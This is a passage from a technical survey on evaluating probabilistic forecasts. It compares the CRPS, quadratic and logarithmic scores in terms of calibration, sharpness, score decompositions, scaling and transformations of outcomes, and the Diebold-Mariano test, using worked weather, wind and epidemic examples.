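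Leutbecher and Haiden conclude from the best-spread result that tuning an ensemble to minimise the CRPS of biased forecasts gives it too much spread, so users who then remove the bias are left with forecasts that are too wide. They recommend also scoring the bias-corrected forecasts when deciding how much spread an ensemble should have. With a bias of one standard deviation and the CRPS-minimising spread of 1.47, removing the bias afterwards leaves an expected CRPS 4.5 percent higher than the correct spread would give (worked calculation). The problem is slightly worse with the quadratic score, whose best spread at that bias is 1.53.

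## Calibration and sharpness under each score

A proper score combines a forecast's calibration and sharpness in one number, but an analyst can also check the two separately. These checks help explain a ranking, including when the CRPS and the quadratic score rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters differently.

### Checking calibration

The usual check of calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome, $F(y)$. For a forecast of $N(15, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 18 °C, the PIT value is 0.93. If the outcomes come from the forecast distributions, a tenth of them should fall below the forecasts' 10 percent quantiles, another tenth between the 10 and 20 percent quantiles, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate.

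The shape of the histogram gives a hint about the error:

- A U shape often means that the forecasts are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in their tails.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
- A slope from one side to the other means that the forecasts are biased.

For an ensemble, the analyst plots a rank histogram of the outcome's position among the members and interprets it like a PIT histogram. When a forecast has a point mass, such as a 40 percent chance of exactly 0 mm of rain, $F$ jumps at that value. On a dry day the analyst draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.4.

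Coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside a forecast interval. The central 90 percent interval of $N(15, 2^2)$ runs from 11.7 to 18.3 °C, and over many days such intervals should contain about 90 percent of the outcomes. If the true distribution is Gaussian, coverage is 59 percent for forecasts with half the true spread, 99.9 percent for forecasts with twice the true spread, and 74 percent for forecasts with the right spread but a bias of one standard deviation (worked calculations). The PIT histogram also shows the coverage of the 90 percent interval, as the share of values between 0.05 and 0.95, but a single percentage is easier to report.

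Both checks need outcomes that the model has not seen. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, use models that pass exactly through every known value of a function and issue Gaussian forecasts elsewhere. At the known points the forecast puts all its probability on the correct value, so coverage there is 100 percent however bad the other forecasts are. On 1,500 new test points, a model fitted by maximum likelihood made accurate point predictions but had poorly calibrated distributions.

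### Sharpness subject to calibration

To measure sharpness, the analyst averages the forecasts' spreads or the widths of their central intervals. Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths as well, because real forecasts are often much wider on some days than on others.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They conjecture that this is equivalent to looking for the true distribution, provided that the notion of calibration is strict enough.

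Checking for a flat PIT histogram is not strict enough, because a forecaster can pass while being sharper than the truth, as a construction from their paper shows. Suppose the truth alternates between $N(0,1)$ and $N(0, 0.25^2)$. On the first kind of day a forecaster issues an equal mixture of $N(0,1)$ and $N(0, 0.5^2)$, and on the second kind the same mixture with its scale halved. The errors on the two kinds of day cancel, so the histogram is exactly flat, yet the forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, against 0.53 for the true distributions. The CRPS and the quadratic score are both proper, so they still favour the truth. The forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.361 against 0.353 for the truth, and the expected quadratic score is −0.655 against −0.705 (worked calculations).

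### Four simulated forecasters

Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation to show how little a flat histogram proves. Each day, nature draws a number $\mu$ from $N(0,1)$, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, and then draws the outcome from $N(\mu, 1)$. Four forecasters compete over 10,000 days:

- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 1)$.
- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.
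- The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of $N(\mu, 1)$ and the same distribution moved by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, after an example that Thomas Hamill published in 2001, picks one of three flawed forecasts at random. Two have the right spread and a bias of 0.5 in opposite directions, and the third has a spread of 1.3.

All four produce PIT histograms that look flat. The table gives the simulation's results, with a column for the expected quadratic score (worked calculation).

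| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 | −0.282 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 | −0.255 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 | −0.251 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 | −0.199 |

The forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but ranking them by interval width gives the same order as all three scores. Another check compares the average of the forecast cumulative distribution functions with the observed frequencies. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster fail this check because their forecasts, taken together, are too spread out, but the climatological forecaster passes it too.

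Real forecasts are rarely so evenly matched on calibration. The same paper compares 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the Oregon–Washington border. A simple method that centres its forecast on the latest observation had a flat PIT histogram, while a standard time-series model had a hump-shaped one. The time-series model still had a better CRPS (1.12 m/s against 1.20) and narrower 90 percent intervals on average (6.55 m/s against 7.51). A third method, which also used data from nearby weather towers, had a flat histogram, the narrowest intervals (5.31 m/s) and the best CRPS (0.97 m/s).

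### The reward for sharpness

The rest of this section uses a stricter definition of calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, for each distribution it issues, the outcomes on the days with that forecast follow that distribution. Of the four forecasters, only the ideal and climatological ones are auto-calibrated.

An auto-calibrated forecaster has no divergence, so the expected score is just the score entropy of the forecasts. For a Gaussian forecast with spread $s$, the formulas from the previous section give

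$$\text{CRPS: } \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}, \qquad \text{quadratic: } -\frac{1}{2s\sqrt{\pi}}, \qquad \text{logarithmic: } \ln s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e).$$

All three fall as $s$ shrinks, though at different rates, so all three reward sharpness. The table shows how much a calibrated forecaster gains from three cuts in spread (worked calculations).

| Cut in spread | Gain in CRPS | Gain in quadratic score | Gain in logarithmic score |
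|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 °C | 0.56 | 0.024 | 0.29 |
| 2 to 1 °C | 0.56 | 0.141 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 0.5 °C | 0.28 | 0.282 | 0.69 |

Reducing the forecast spread $s$ by one degree improves the CRPS by the same amount whatever the initial spread. The logarithmic score instead improves by the same amount for equal proportional reductions. The quadratic score depends on $1/s$, so a one-degree reduction improves it six times as much when the spread starts at 2 °C as when it starts at 4 °C.

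When spreads vary from day to day, the CRPS ranks calibrated Gaussian forecasters by the arithmetic mean of their spreads, the logarithmic score by the geometric mean, and the quadratic score by the harmonic mean, with smaller means ranking better. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values, so a few very sharp forecasts can outweigh many vague ones under the quadratic score.

### Sharpness without Gaussians

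For Gaussians, "sharper" means a smaller spread, but for other shapes the word is ambiguous. One forecast might spread its probability evenly over 15 to 17 °C, while another puts half evenly over 15 to 16 °C and half evenly over 25 to 26 °C. Both have a density of 0.5 wherever the density is not zero, so both have a quadratic score entropy of −0.5 and a logarithmic score entropy of 0.69. Their CRPS entropies work out to 0.33 and 2.58 °C. The two forecasts are therefore equally sharp under the density-based scores, but the first is sharper under the CRPS.

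Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, sides with the density-based view. He argues that interval widths do not extend naturally to several dimensions, that variance depends on where the probability sits as well as on how concentrated it is, and that entropy is hard to interpret and can rank two distributions against their concentration. His measure for $n$ possible outcomes sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$, and computes

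$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{2j - n - 1}{n-1}\, p_{(j)}.$$

This is a rescaled Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all outcomes are equally likely and 1 when one outcome has all the probability. With four outcomes, probabilities of 0, 0, ½ and ½ give 0.67, and 0, 0, ¼ and ¾ give 0.83. If the possible temperatures fill 20 one-degree bins, both forecasts in the example above get 18/19, or about 0.95.

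For a continuous quantity, the measure requires a bounded range, and the result depends on the range chosen. Syrjänen presents it as a diagnostic to use alongside calibration checks, since it does not depend on outcomes. It suits a temperature forecast only if the user does not care that the two likely ranges are ten degrees apart. For most physical quantities, users probably do care about such distances, and the average spread or interval width is then the better summary.

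### More information gives a better score

Sharpness that comes from knowing more improves the expected score under every rule. As the previous section noted, an ideal forecaster, who issues the exact distribution implied by what they know, never has a worse expected score than an ideal forecaster who knows only part of that information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, add that under a strictly proper score their expected scores are equal only if the two forecasters always issue the same distribution. This happens when the extra information has no bearing on the outcome once the shared information is known.

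To prove this, we condition on everything the better-informed forecaster knows on a given day. The outcome then follows that forecaster's distribution, so by propriety no other forecast has a better expected score that day. This includes the rival's forecast, which depends only on things the better-informed forecaster also knows. Averaging over days preserves the inequality.

The result requires a score for the whole distribution. In an example adapted from Holzmann and Eulert, a fair coin decides whether the outcome comes from $N(0,1)$ or from $N(-1.645, 2^2)$. Both distributions and their mixture have the same 95 percent quantile, 1.645, so a forecaster who sees the coin gains nothing on a score for that quantile alone. That forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.846, compared with 0.985 for a forecaster who doesn't see the coin (worked calculation).

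### Two calibrated forecasters, two winners

The theorem does not cover the case where each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. Suppose forecaster A alternates between a spread of 0.6 and 1.45, forecaster B always has a spread of 1, and both are ideal given what they know.

Such a pair can exist. Let $Y$ be the difference between tomorrow's noon temperature and the seasonal average, with distribution $N(0, 2^2)$. Each forecaster gets a reading equal to $Y$ plus independent Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance $4s^2/(4-s^2)$, the conditional distribution of $Y$ given a reading $z$ is Gaussian with mean $(1 - s^2/4)\,z$ and standard deviation $s$.

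- B's noise has variance 1.33 every day, and B issues $N(0.75z,\ 1)$.
- A's noise has variance 0.40 or 4.43, depending on a fair coin that A sees. A issues $N(0.91z,\ 0.6^2)$ on the good days and $N(0.474z,\ 1.45^2)$ on the bad ones.

Both forecasters are auto-calibrated, so the expected score of each is the average score entropy of its forecasts. The last row of the table adds a forecaster who sees both readings and the coin (worked calculations).

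| Forecaster | CRPS | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (spread 0.6 or 1.45) | 0.578 | −0.332 | 1.349 |
| B (spread 1) | 0.564 | −0.282 | 1.419 |
| Both readings | 0.405 | −0.421 | 1.053 |

B scores better than A under the CRPS, but A scores better under the quadratic and logarithmic scores. A's spreads have an arithmetic mean of 1.025, a geometric mean of 0.933 and a harmonic mean of 0.849, so only the arithmetic mean is above B's spread of 1. The combined forecaster scores better than both under all three scores, as the theorem implies.

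If A keeps a spread of 0.6 on the good days, A's spread on the bad days can rise, before A loses to B, to 1.4 under the CRPS, 1.67 under the logarithmic score and 3 under the quadratic score (worked calculations, with a more variable climate where the last figure requires it). Calibration checks cannot show which score to prefer, since neither forecaster has a calibration error to correct. The choice depends on whether the user gains more from very precise forecasts on some days or from fairly precise forecasts on all of them.

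### Splitting a mean score into three parts

When two scores rank real forecasters differently, decomposing each mean score into calibration and information components helps show how much of the difference comes from each.

Collect the days on which the forecaster issued the distribution $F$, and let $C$ be the distribution of the outcomes on those days. $C$ is the recalibrated forecast, the best forecast anyone could make from knowing only what the forecaster issued. Let $M$ be the distribution of outcomes over all days. The split takes two steps:

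1. The expected score of $F$ on those days is the divergence of $F$ from $C$ plus the score entropy of $C$. Averaging over all days gives the miscalibration part plus the average entropy of the recalibrated forecasts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves this identity for forecasts of categories.
2. Issuing $M$ every day would have an expected score equal to the entropy of $M$. It also equals the average entropy of $C$ plus the average divergence of $M$ from $C$.

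Combining the two gives

$$\text{mean score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the average divergence of the forecast from its recalibrated version. Discrimination is the average divergence of $M$ from the recalibrated forecasts, so it is large when the forecasts distinguish between days with different outcomes. Uncertainty is the score entropy of $M$, which is the same for all forecasters. Older papers call the first two parts reliability and resolution.

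Allan Murphy derived the split for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score for outcomes with finitely many possible values. He sees it as a justification for using proper scores, because both parts correspond to qualities that people want in a forecast for independent reasons.

The next table shows the split for A, B and two miscalibrated forecasters. The miscalibrated forecasters both see B's reading and issue the right mean, but one reports a spread of 2 and the other 0.5. The uncertainty is 1.128 for the CRPS and −0.141 for the quadratic score (worked calculations).

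| Forecaster | CRPS miscalibration | CRPS discrimination | Quadratic miscalibration | Quadratic discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 0 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Too wide | 0.092 | 0.564 | 0.066 | 0.141 |
| Too narrow | 0.046 | 0.564 | 0.133 | 0.141 |

The CRPS and the quadratic score rank the last two forecasters differently, as they did in the previous section. Here, though, the two forecasters have the same information and identical discrimination parts, so the rankings differ only because each score penalizes a different wrong spread more heavily. Recalibrating both forecasts would remove the disagreement, so the sensible response is to do that and score them again.

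For A and B, the miscalibration parts are zero and the disagreement comes entirely from the discrimination parts. No correction will remove it, so the analyst has to decide which score matches the use of the forecast. With real data, both parts usually differ, and a practical first step is to check whether the ranking would still depend on the score if the miscalibration parts were zero.

### Estimating the parts from data

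Forecasters rarely issue the same distribution twice. If every forecast is different, each group contains one day. The recalibrated forecast then puts all its probability on that day's outcome and has a CRPS of zero, so the whole score counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* that this makes the direct estimate, which Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005, useless in practice.

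Hersbach (2000) introduced the most common alternative for ensembles. For each gap between neighbouring members, it compares the forecast probability of an outcome below the gap with the observed frequency, squares the difference and weights it by the average width of the gap. The sum is the reliability part, which is closely related to the rank histogram. The method takes little computation, but Arnold and colleagues note that the discrimination part is only a remainder and can be negative. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, adds that the parts are not additive. The CRPS of two seasons together is the weighted average of the seasonal CRPS values, but its reliability part is not the weighted average of the seasonal reliability parts.

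Arnold and colleagues propose a third method, which replaces exact grouping with an ordering. If one forecast gives a higher probability than another of exceeding every threshold, its recalibrated version must not give a lower probability at any threshold. Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this constraint, the method picks the one with the lowest mean CRPS. Miscalibration and discrimination cannot be negative, because the original forecasts and the constant forecast $M$ also satisfy the constraint and so cannot have a lower mean CRPS than the recalibrated forecasts.

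The CDFs of Gaussian forecasts with different spreads cross somewhere, so strictly speaking the forecasts can't be ordered. One workaround is to cut off the far tails, where many of the crossings occur, as long as this changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth.

The size of the miscalibration part of the CRPS depends heavily on the decomposition method. For one-day forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt airport by a 52-member ensemble, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty part was 1.21 mm. The miscalibration part was 0.08 mm (11 percent of the score) by a modified version of Hersbach's method, 0.16 mm by adding up Brier score decompositions over thresholds, and 0.34 mm (45 percent) by the ordering method. The parts are therefore comparable between forecasters only if they were computed with the same method.

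Measures of calibration and discrimination can still be informative when used consistently. Across four European cities, the raw ensemble had high discrimination and poor calibration. Statistical corrections improved the CRPS. Corrections that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better than more flexible ones but were less well calibrated. In eight machine-learning test problems, Monte Carlo dropout also had high discrimination and poor calibration.

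The ordering method does not carry over to density-based scores because its recalibrated forecasts are sets of point masses, which have no density. Arnold and colleagues say that they know of no alternative method for the logarithmic score with the same guarantees, and the quadratic score has the same problem. One can instead sort the outcomes into bins, so that Bröcker's result applies, and group similar forecasts by hand, but the estimates then depend on the bins and groups. The CRPS therefore has a practical advantage when the aim is to diagnose forecasts as well as to rank them.

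### Does training on the CRPS give calibrated tails?

Many forecasting models learn by minimising a proper score on past data. Strict propriety guarantees that this finds the true distribution only if the model can represent it and there is enough data. Otherwise the fitted model is only the best-scoring approximation on the past data, and it can be miscalibrated.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mixture of two forecasts. The first is calibrated overall but not in the upper tail. The second matches the true distribution above the true mean but is twice as wide as it should be below it. The mixture with the best logarithmic score gives the first forecast a weight of 0.72. It scores 1.52, against 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone, but it is not calibrated overall or in the tail.

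They then tested CRPS training on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They defined an extreme as a speed above 12.5 m/s, roughly the top 2.5 percent. They checked whether each model predicted extremes as often as they occurred, and whether the PIT values computed from the part of the forecast above 12.5 m/s were evenly spread. A simple regression model looked well calibrated over all days, but its upper tail was too light.

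The results for a neural network version were more worrying. The team trained it 100 times, changing only the random elements. All 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated for extreme winds and others were badly miscalibrated. With a more flexible model that generates samples instead of assuming a distribution, all 100 versions were miscalibrated for extremes.

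The CRPS divergence adds up squared gaps between forecast and true probabilities, which suggests why it penalizes errors in the tails only lightly. If a wind speed has a 2.5 percent chance of being exceeded and the forecast gives 1.25 percent, the squared gap is 0.00016. A forecast of 45 percent where the true chance is 50 percent gives a squared gap of 0.0025, sixteen times as large, although the first forecast halves the risk of a storm. The quadratic score also squares gaps, so it should be little more sensitive to tail errors, while the logarithmic score is more sensitive to them.

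Wessel and colleagues added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training objective. For the simple regression model, one setting of the penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65 percent, but it made the CRPS 4.8 percent worse and nearly tripled overall miscalibration, which had been small. Adding a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above 12.5 m/s reduced tail miscalibration less, by 45 percent, but made the ordinary CRPS only 0.09 percent worse.

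## Averaging scores over many outcomes and testing the difference

The comparisons so far have mostly used expected scores for one quantity. In practice, an analyst averages scores over a finite record, so the difference between two averages may be due to chance. The record also often mixes quantities of very different sizes, such as case counts for Malta and Germany, and the average may then mainly reflect one part of the record.

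Suppose forecasters A and B each predict a small series, with outcomes following $N(0, 1)$, and a large series, with outcomes following $N(0, 100^2)$. A forecasts twice the true standard deviation for the small series and the exact distribution for the large one. B does the reverse. Each therefore makes the same relative error once, and the table shows how it affects their scores (worked calculations).

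| Score | A's loss, on the small series | B's loss, on the large series | Better average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | 9.2 | A |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.00066 | B |
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.318 | tie |

The factors of 100 in the table follow from the scaling law in the section on Gaussian forecasts. B would have to get the large series' spread right to within about 8 percent to lose as little as A under the CRPS. Under the quadratic score, B could issue a uselessly vague forecast for that series and still lose less than 0.003.

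The winners also depend on the units. If the large series is in grams, converting it to kilograms reduces its true spread from 100 to 0.1. B's CRPS loss becomes 0.0092 and its quadratic loss becomes 0.66, so B now wins under the CRPS and A wins under the quadratic score.

Users may want weighting by scale. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give the example of disease counts by county, where weighting every county equally would give more weight to each person in a small county. But scale weighting can be extreme. When they fitted a model to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, removing the 20 or so busiest segments halved the mean CRPS.

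### Scaled scores

Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in location or spread, measured relative to the true spread, worsens the expected score by the same amount whatever the true spread is. The logarithmic score has this property, but the CRPS and the quadratic score don't. They do not require the score itself to be independent of scale, because such a score would ignore sharpness.

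Their alternative is the scaled CRPS. With $X$ and $X'$ as independent draws from the forecast, and with the sign set so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \frac12 \ln \mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

For a forecast of $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, this is $3.12/2.26 + 0.41 = 1.79$. The ratio measures the forecast error relative to the forecast's stated uncertainty. Used alone, it would reward forecasts that are too wide. If the truth is $N(0,1)$, for example, the expected ratio falls from 1 towards 0.71 as the forecast spread grows. The logarithm penalizes wider forecasts and makes the score strictly proper.

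Under the scaled CRPS, A and B tie with a loss of 0.137 each. On a single series, a forecast with twice the true spread has a loss of 0.137, and one with half the true spread has a loss of 0.235, so the scaled CRPS favors the wide forecast. The logarithmic score also favors it, but the ordinary CRPS does not (worked calculations).

The same method, dividing the score by the forecast's own score entropy and then adding the logarithm of that entropy, works for any proper score that is always positive. It could be applied to the continuous ranked logarithmic score, but not to the quadratic score, which can be positive or negative.

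Bolin and Wallin tested whether scaling helps to pick the right model. They simulated 500 series of 600 outcomes whose volatility changed over time, and compared the true model with versions whose spread was slightly off. The true model scored best about equally often under the scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score, and considerably less often under the CRPS. A simulation of spatial data gave a similar result. Because the CRPS is proper, the true model would also score best under it in a long enough record, so the benefit of scaling is that the comparison needs less data.

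The scaled CRPS cannot grade a single-valued forecast or an ensemble whose members are all equal, because its denominator is then zero. It is also as sensitive to outliers as the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin offer a robust version that stops counting distance beyond a fixed cap, but the cap breaks the scale invariance. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, reports their conjecture that no score can be both robust and scale invariant. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends scale invariance to the tails, for uses such as forecasting extreme rainfall at many locations.

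Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, remove the scale completely. They replace the outcome with its PIT value $v = F(y)$ and compute the CRPS of a uniform forecast on 0 to 1, which comes to

$$\tfrac13 - v + v^2.$$

The result has no units, so an analyst can combine scores from questions measured in metres and in micrograms. Multiplying the score by four and then subtracting a third gives $(2v-1)^2$, which has a known distribution when the expert is calibrated. Nane and Cooke used this to compute an exact p-value for each expert from as few as seven questions, and applied the method to 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts.

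It is much weaker for ranking forecasts, and they state that it is not proper. A forecaster whose median is always exactly right gets the best possible score, however wide the forecasts are. A forecast with twice the true spread has an expected score of 0.115, better than the 0.167 of the true distribution (worked calculation). The score also doesn't detect consistent bias, since PIT values of 0.4 every time give the same score as an even mix of 0.4 and 0.6. It works as a calibration check, but a separate measure is needed for how informative the forecasts are.

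### Reference forecasts and ranks

A more common remedy is to divide each model's score by that of a simple reference forecast. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks, uses a reference that repeats the last season's values, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios over tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) does much the same, but limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task dominates the mean. With a geometric mean, the ranking of models doesn't depend on the choice of reference, as long as no ratio reaches those limits.

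In the two-series example, with the true distributions as the reference, A's expected CRPS ratios are 1.16 and 1 and B's are 1 and 1.16, so A and B tie. Ratios make no sense for the quadratic score, which can be negative. Doubling the forecast's spread on the small series worsens the expected score from −0.282 to −0.216, but the ratio is 0.77, which would look like an improvement.

Bolin and Wallin point out that dividing by a reference score generally makes a proper score improper, because the denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose an outcome is 1 or 3 with equal chances and the reference always forecasts 0, so its absolute error is 1 or 3. If the evaluator divides each day's CRPS by the reference's error that day, a miss when the outcome is 3 counts a third as much as an equal miss when it is 1. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by giving the outcome 1 a probability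 of 75 percent instead of the true 50 percent (worked calculation).

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, allow scaling by anything known when the forecast was made, such as past observations, but warn against scaling by the later outcome. Both practices are in use. *TimeRSI* (2026) explains that one standard quantile loss divides by past seasonal differences, while the CRPS in the TIME benchmark divides by the size of the outcomes being scored. Dividing one long average by another should do much less harm than dividing day by day, and Bosse and colleagues describe skill scores that use such ratios of averages as established and largely unproblematic.

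Ranking the models within each question removes the units but discards the size of the differences. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) and *fev-bench* warn that rank-based measures also change when models are added to or removed from the comparison. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) studies cases where the mean rank and the mean scaled score choose different models, including an experiment on about 30,000 series from the M5 forecasting competition. It recommends the mean scaled score.

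Ranking forecasts on single outcomes is worse, because it rewards overconfidence. If the truth is $N(0,1)$, a forecast of $N(0, 0.9^2)$ gets a lower CRPS than the true distribution on 57 percent of outcomes (worked calculation). But its CRPS is higher on the other outcomes, and by a larger margin on average. Rankings should therefore use scores averaged over many outcomes.

### Transforming the outcome

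Another option is to change the scale of the outcome before scoring, for example by taking logarithms of both the forecast and the observation. Let $g$ be an increasing function with slope $g'$. The forecast's density at $g(x)$ is then $p(x)/g'(x)$, and the three scores become

$$\mathrm{LogS}: \; -\ln p(y) + \ln g'(y),$$

$$\mathrm{CRPS}: \; \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 g'(x)\,dx,$$

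$$\mathrm{QS}: \; \int \frac{p(x)^2}{g'(x)}\,dx - \frac{2p(y)}{g'(y)}.$$

Transforming the outcome with $g$ adds the same term to every forecast's logarithmic score, so differences between forecasts do not change. The CRPS gives more weight to thresholds where $g$ is steep, and the quadratic score gives less weight to densities there. All three scores remain strictly proper, but the CRPS and the quadratic score can rank imperfect forecasts differently after the transformation.

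Du uses wind to show that the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the outcome is measured on another scale. Wind power is a function of the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other. Du compares two twin-peaked forecasts that have the same shape but different centres. The forecast with the better CRPS changes at an outcome of 11.5 on the speed scale, and at the equivalent of 11.935 on the power scale. For any speed between the two, one forecast scores better on speed and the other on power, although each forecast contains the same information on both scales.

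The CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error. If the forecasts are 8 and 12 m/s and the wind blows at 10.1 m/s, the forecast of 12 is closer. If all three speeds are cubed, the errors are 518 and 698, so the forecast of 8 is closer.

The quadratic score's ranking of two forecasts can also reverse between the speed and power scales. Suppose one forecast spreads its probability evenly over 9 to 11 m/s, and another spreads half evenly over 9.5 to 10.5 m/s and half evenly over 14.5 to 15.4 m/s. At an outcome of 10 m/s, the first forecast has the better quadratic score on the speed scale (−0.50 against −0.47), but the second has the better one on the power scale (−0.0021 against −0.0017). The two forecasts have equal logarithmic scores on each scale (worked calculations).

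Because of such reversals, Du doubts that the CRPS and the quadratic score are good tools for decisions, and recommends always reporting the logarithmic score as well. A grid operator might answer that an error in power matters more than an error of the same size in speed, and that the score should reflect this. The reversal would then be harmless as long as the evaluator had a reason for choosing the scale.

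Bosse and colleagues make such a case for epidemics, which grow exponentially. If a forecast misses the average growth rate by 0.05 a day over two weeks, the error in case numbers is about twice as large when the forecast was too high as when it was too low (worked calculation). On the log scale, both errors have the same size, which is the error in the growth rate times the length of the forecast. The CRPS of the logarithms also behaves roughly like a relative error. If the standard deviation of the outcome is proportional to its mean, a perfect forecast's expected score is about the same for small and large countries. For Poisson-distributed counts, taking the square root instead of the logarithm has this effect.

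They checked this on seven models' forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 locations from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using the weighted interval score. Without a transformation, scores grew in proportion to the predicted median raised to a power of 0.83 to 0.89. Taking logarithms would correct for this growth exactly if the power were 1. With logarithms, typical scores for medians of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of about 2, compared with more than 10 after taking square roots.

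The models' ranking on a single forecast mostly stayed the same when the scale changed, but their ranking on average scores changed considerably. On the log scale, the penalty was smaller for failing to predict a downturn after a peak and larger for missing the start of an upswing. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

Bracher and colleagues argue, by contrast, that giving extra weight to places and weeks with many cases directs attention to where public health most needs good forecasts. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring on the log scale as well as the natural scale. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) used the log scale partly because it limits the influence of the extreme forecasts that models often make during exponential growth.

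Zeros have no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added a constant of 1 to every value. The choice of constant affects the weights, and they found that 0.001 would have given the smallest locations the largest weight. The transformation must come before the scoring, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS values afterwards gives an improper score. In their example with a true log-scale spread of 1, a forecaster would do best by reporting 0.9.

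### The Diebold-Mariano test

Once the average is one the analyst trusts, the usual test of whether the difference could be luck is the Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It works for any score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give it in this form for forecasts made $k$ steps ahead:

1. For each of the $n$ outcomes, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's to get $d_t$.
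2. Compute the average difference $\bar d$.
3. Compute the variance $\hat\gamma_0$ of the differences, and the covariances $\hat\gamma_j$ between differences $j$ steps apart, up to $j = k-1$.
4. Combine them into $\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2(\hat\gamma_1 + \dots + \hat\gamma_{k-1})$.
5. Compare $\sqrt{n}\,\bar d/\hat\sigma$ with the standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

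Suppose F and G forecast the temperature two days ahead for ten days, and the table shows F's CRPS minus G's in °C.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The average is −0.2 °C, in F's favor, and the variance is 0.066. If the days were independent, the statistic would be $\sqrt{10} \times (-0.2)/\sqrt{0.066} = -2.46$, with a p-value of 0.014.

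But the days are not independent. Tuesday's forecast was made on Sunday and Wednesday's on Monday, so Tuesday's surprises affect both. The covariance between neighbouring days is 0.017, which raises $\hat\sigma^2$ to $0.066 + 2 \times 0.017 = 0.100$. The statistic becomes −2.00 and the p-value 0.046.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the test relies on a long record. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) advises making the test period as long as possible. Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which roughly allows for the short record, gives a p-value of 0.08.

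In real data, score differences often stay correlated for longer than the forecast horizon implies, as when one model does better throughout a calm season. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020), which adapts the test to density forecasts, cites a finding that slowly fading correlation is the test's most frequent problem with economic data. Lerch and colleagues describe an alternative variance estimate that includes covariances up to about the fourth root of $n$ steps apart and gives distant ones less weight. This estimate tends to be larger in long records, which makes the test more cautious.

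A bootstrap is another option. *EPI-SST* (2026), a paper on epidemic forecasting, uses one that resamples blocks of scores 10,000 times. Resampling blocks of consecutive forecasts preserves short-term correlation, and keeping the two models' scores paired means each resample compares the models on the same outcomes.

### Outliers and the power of the test

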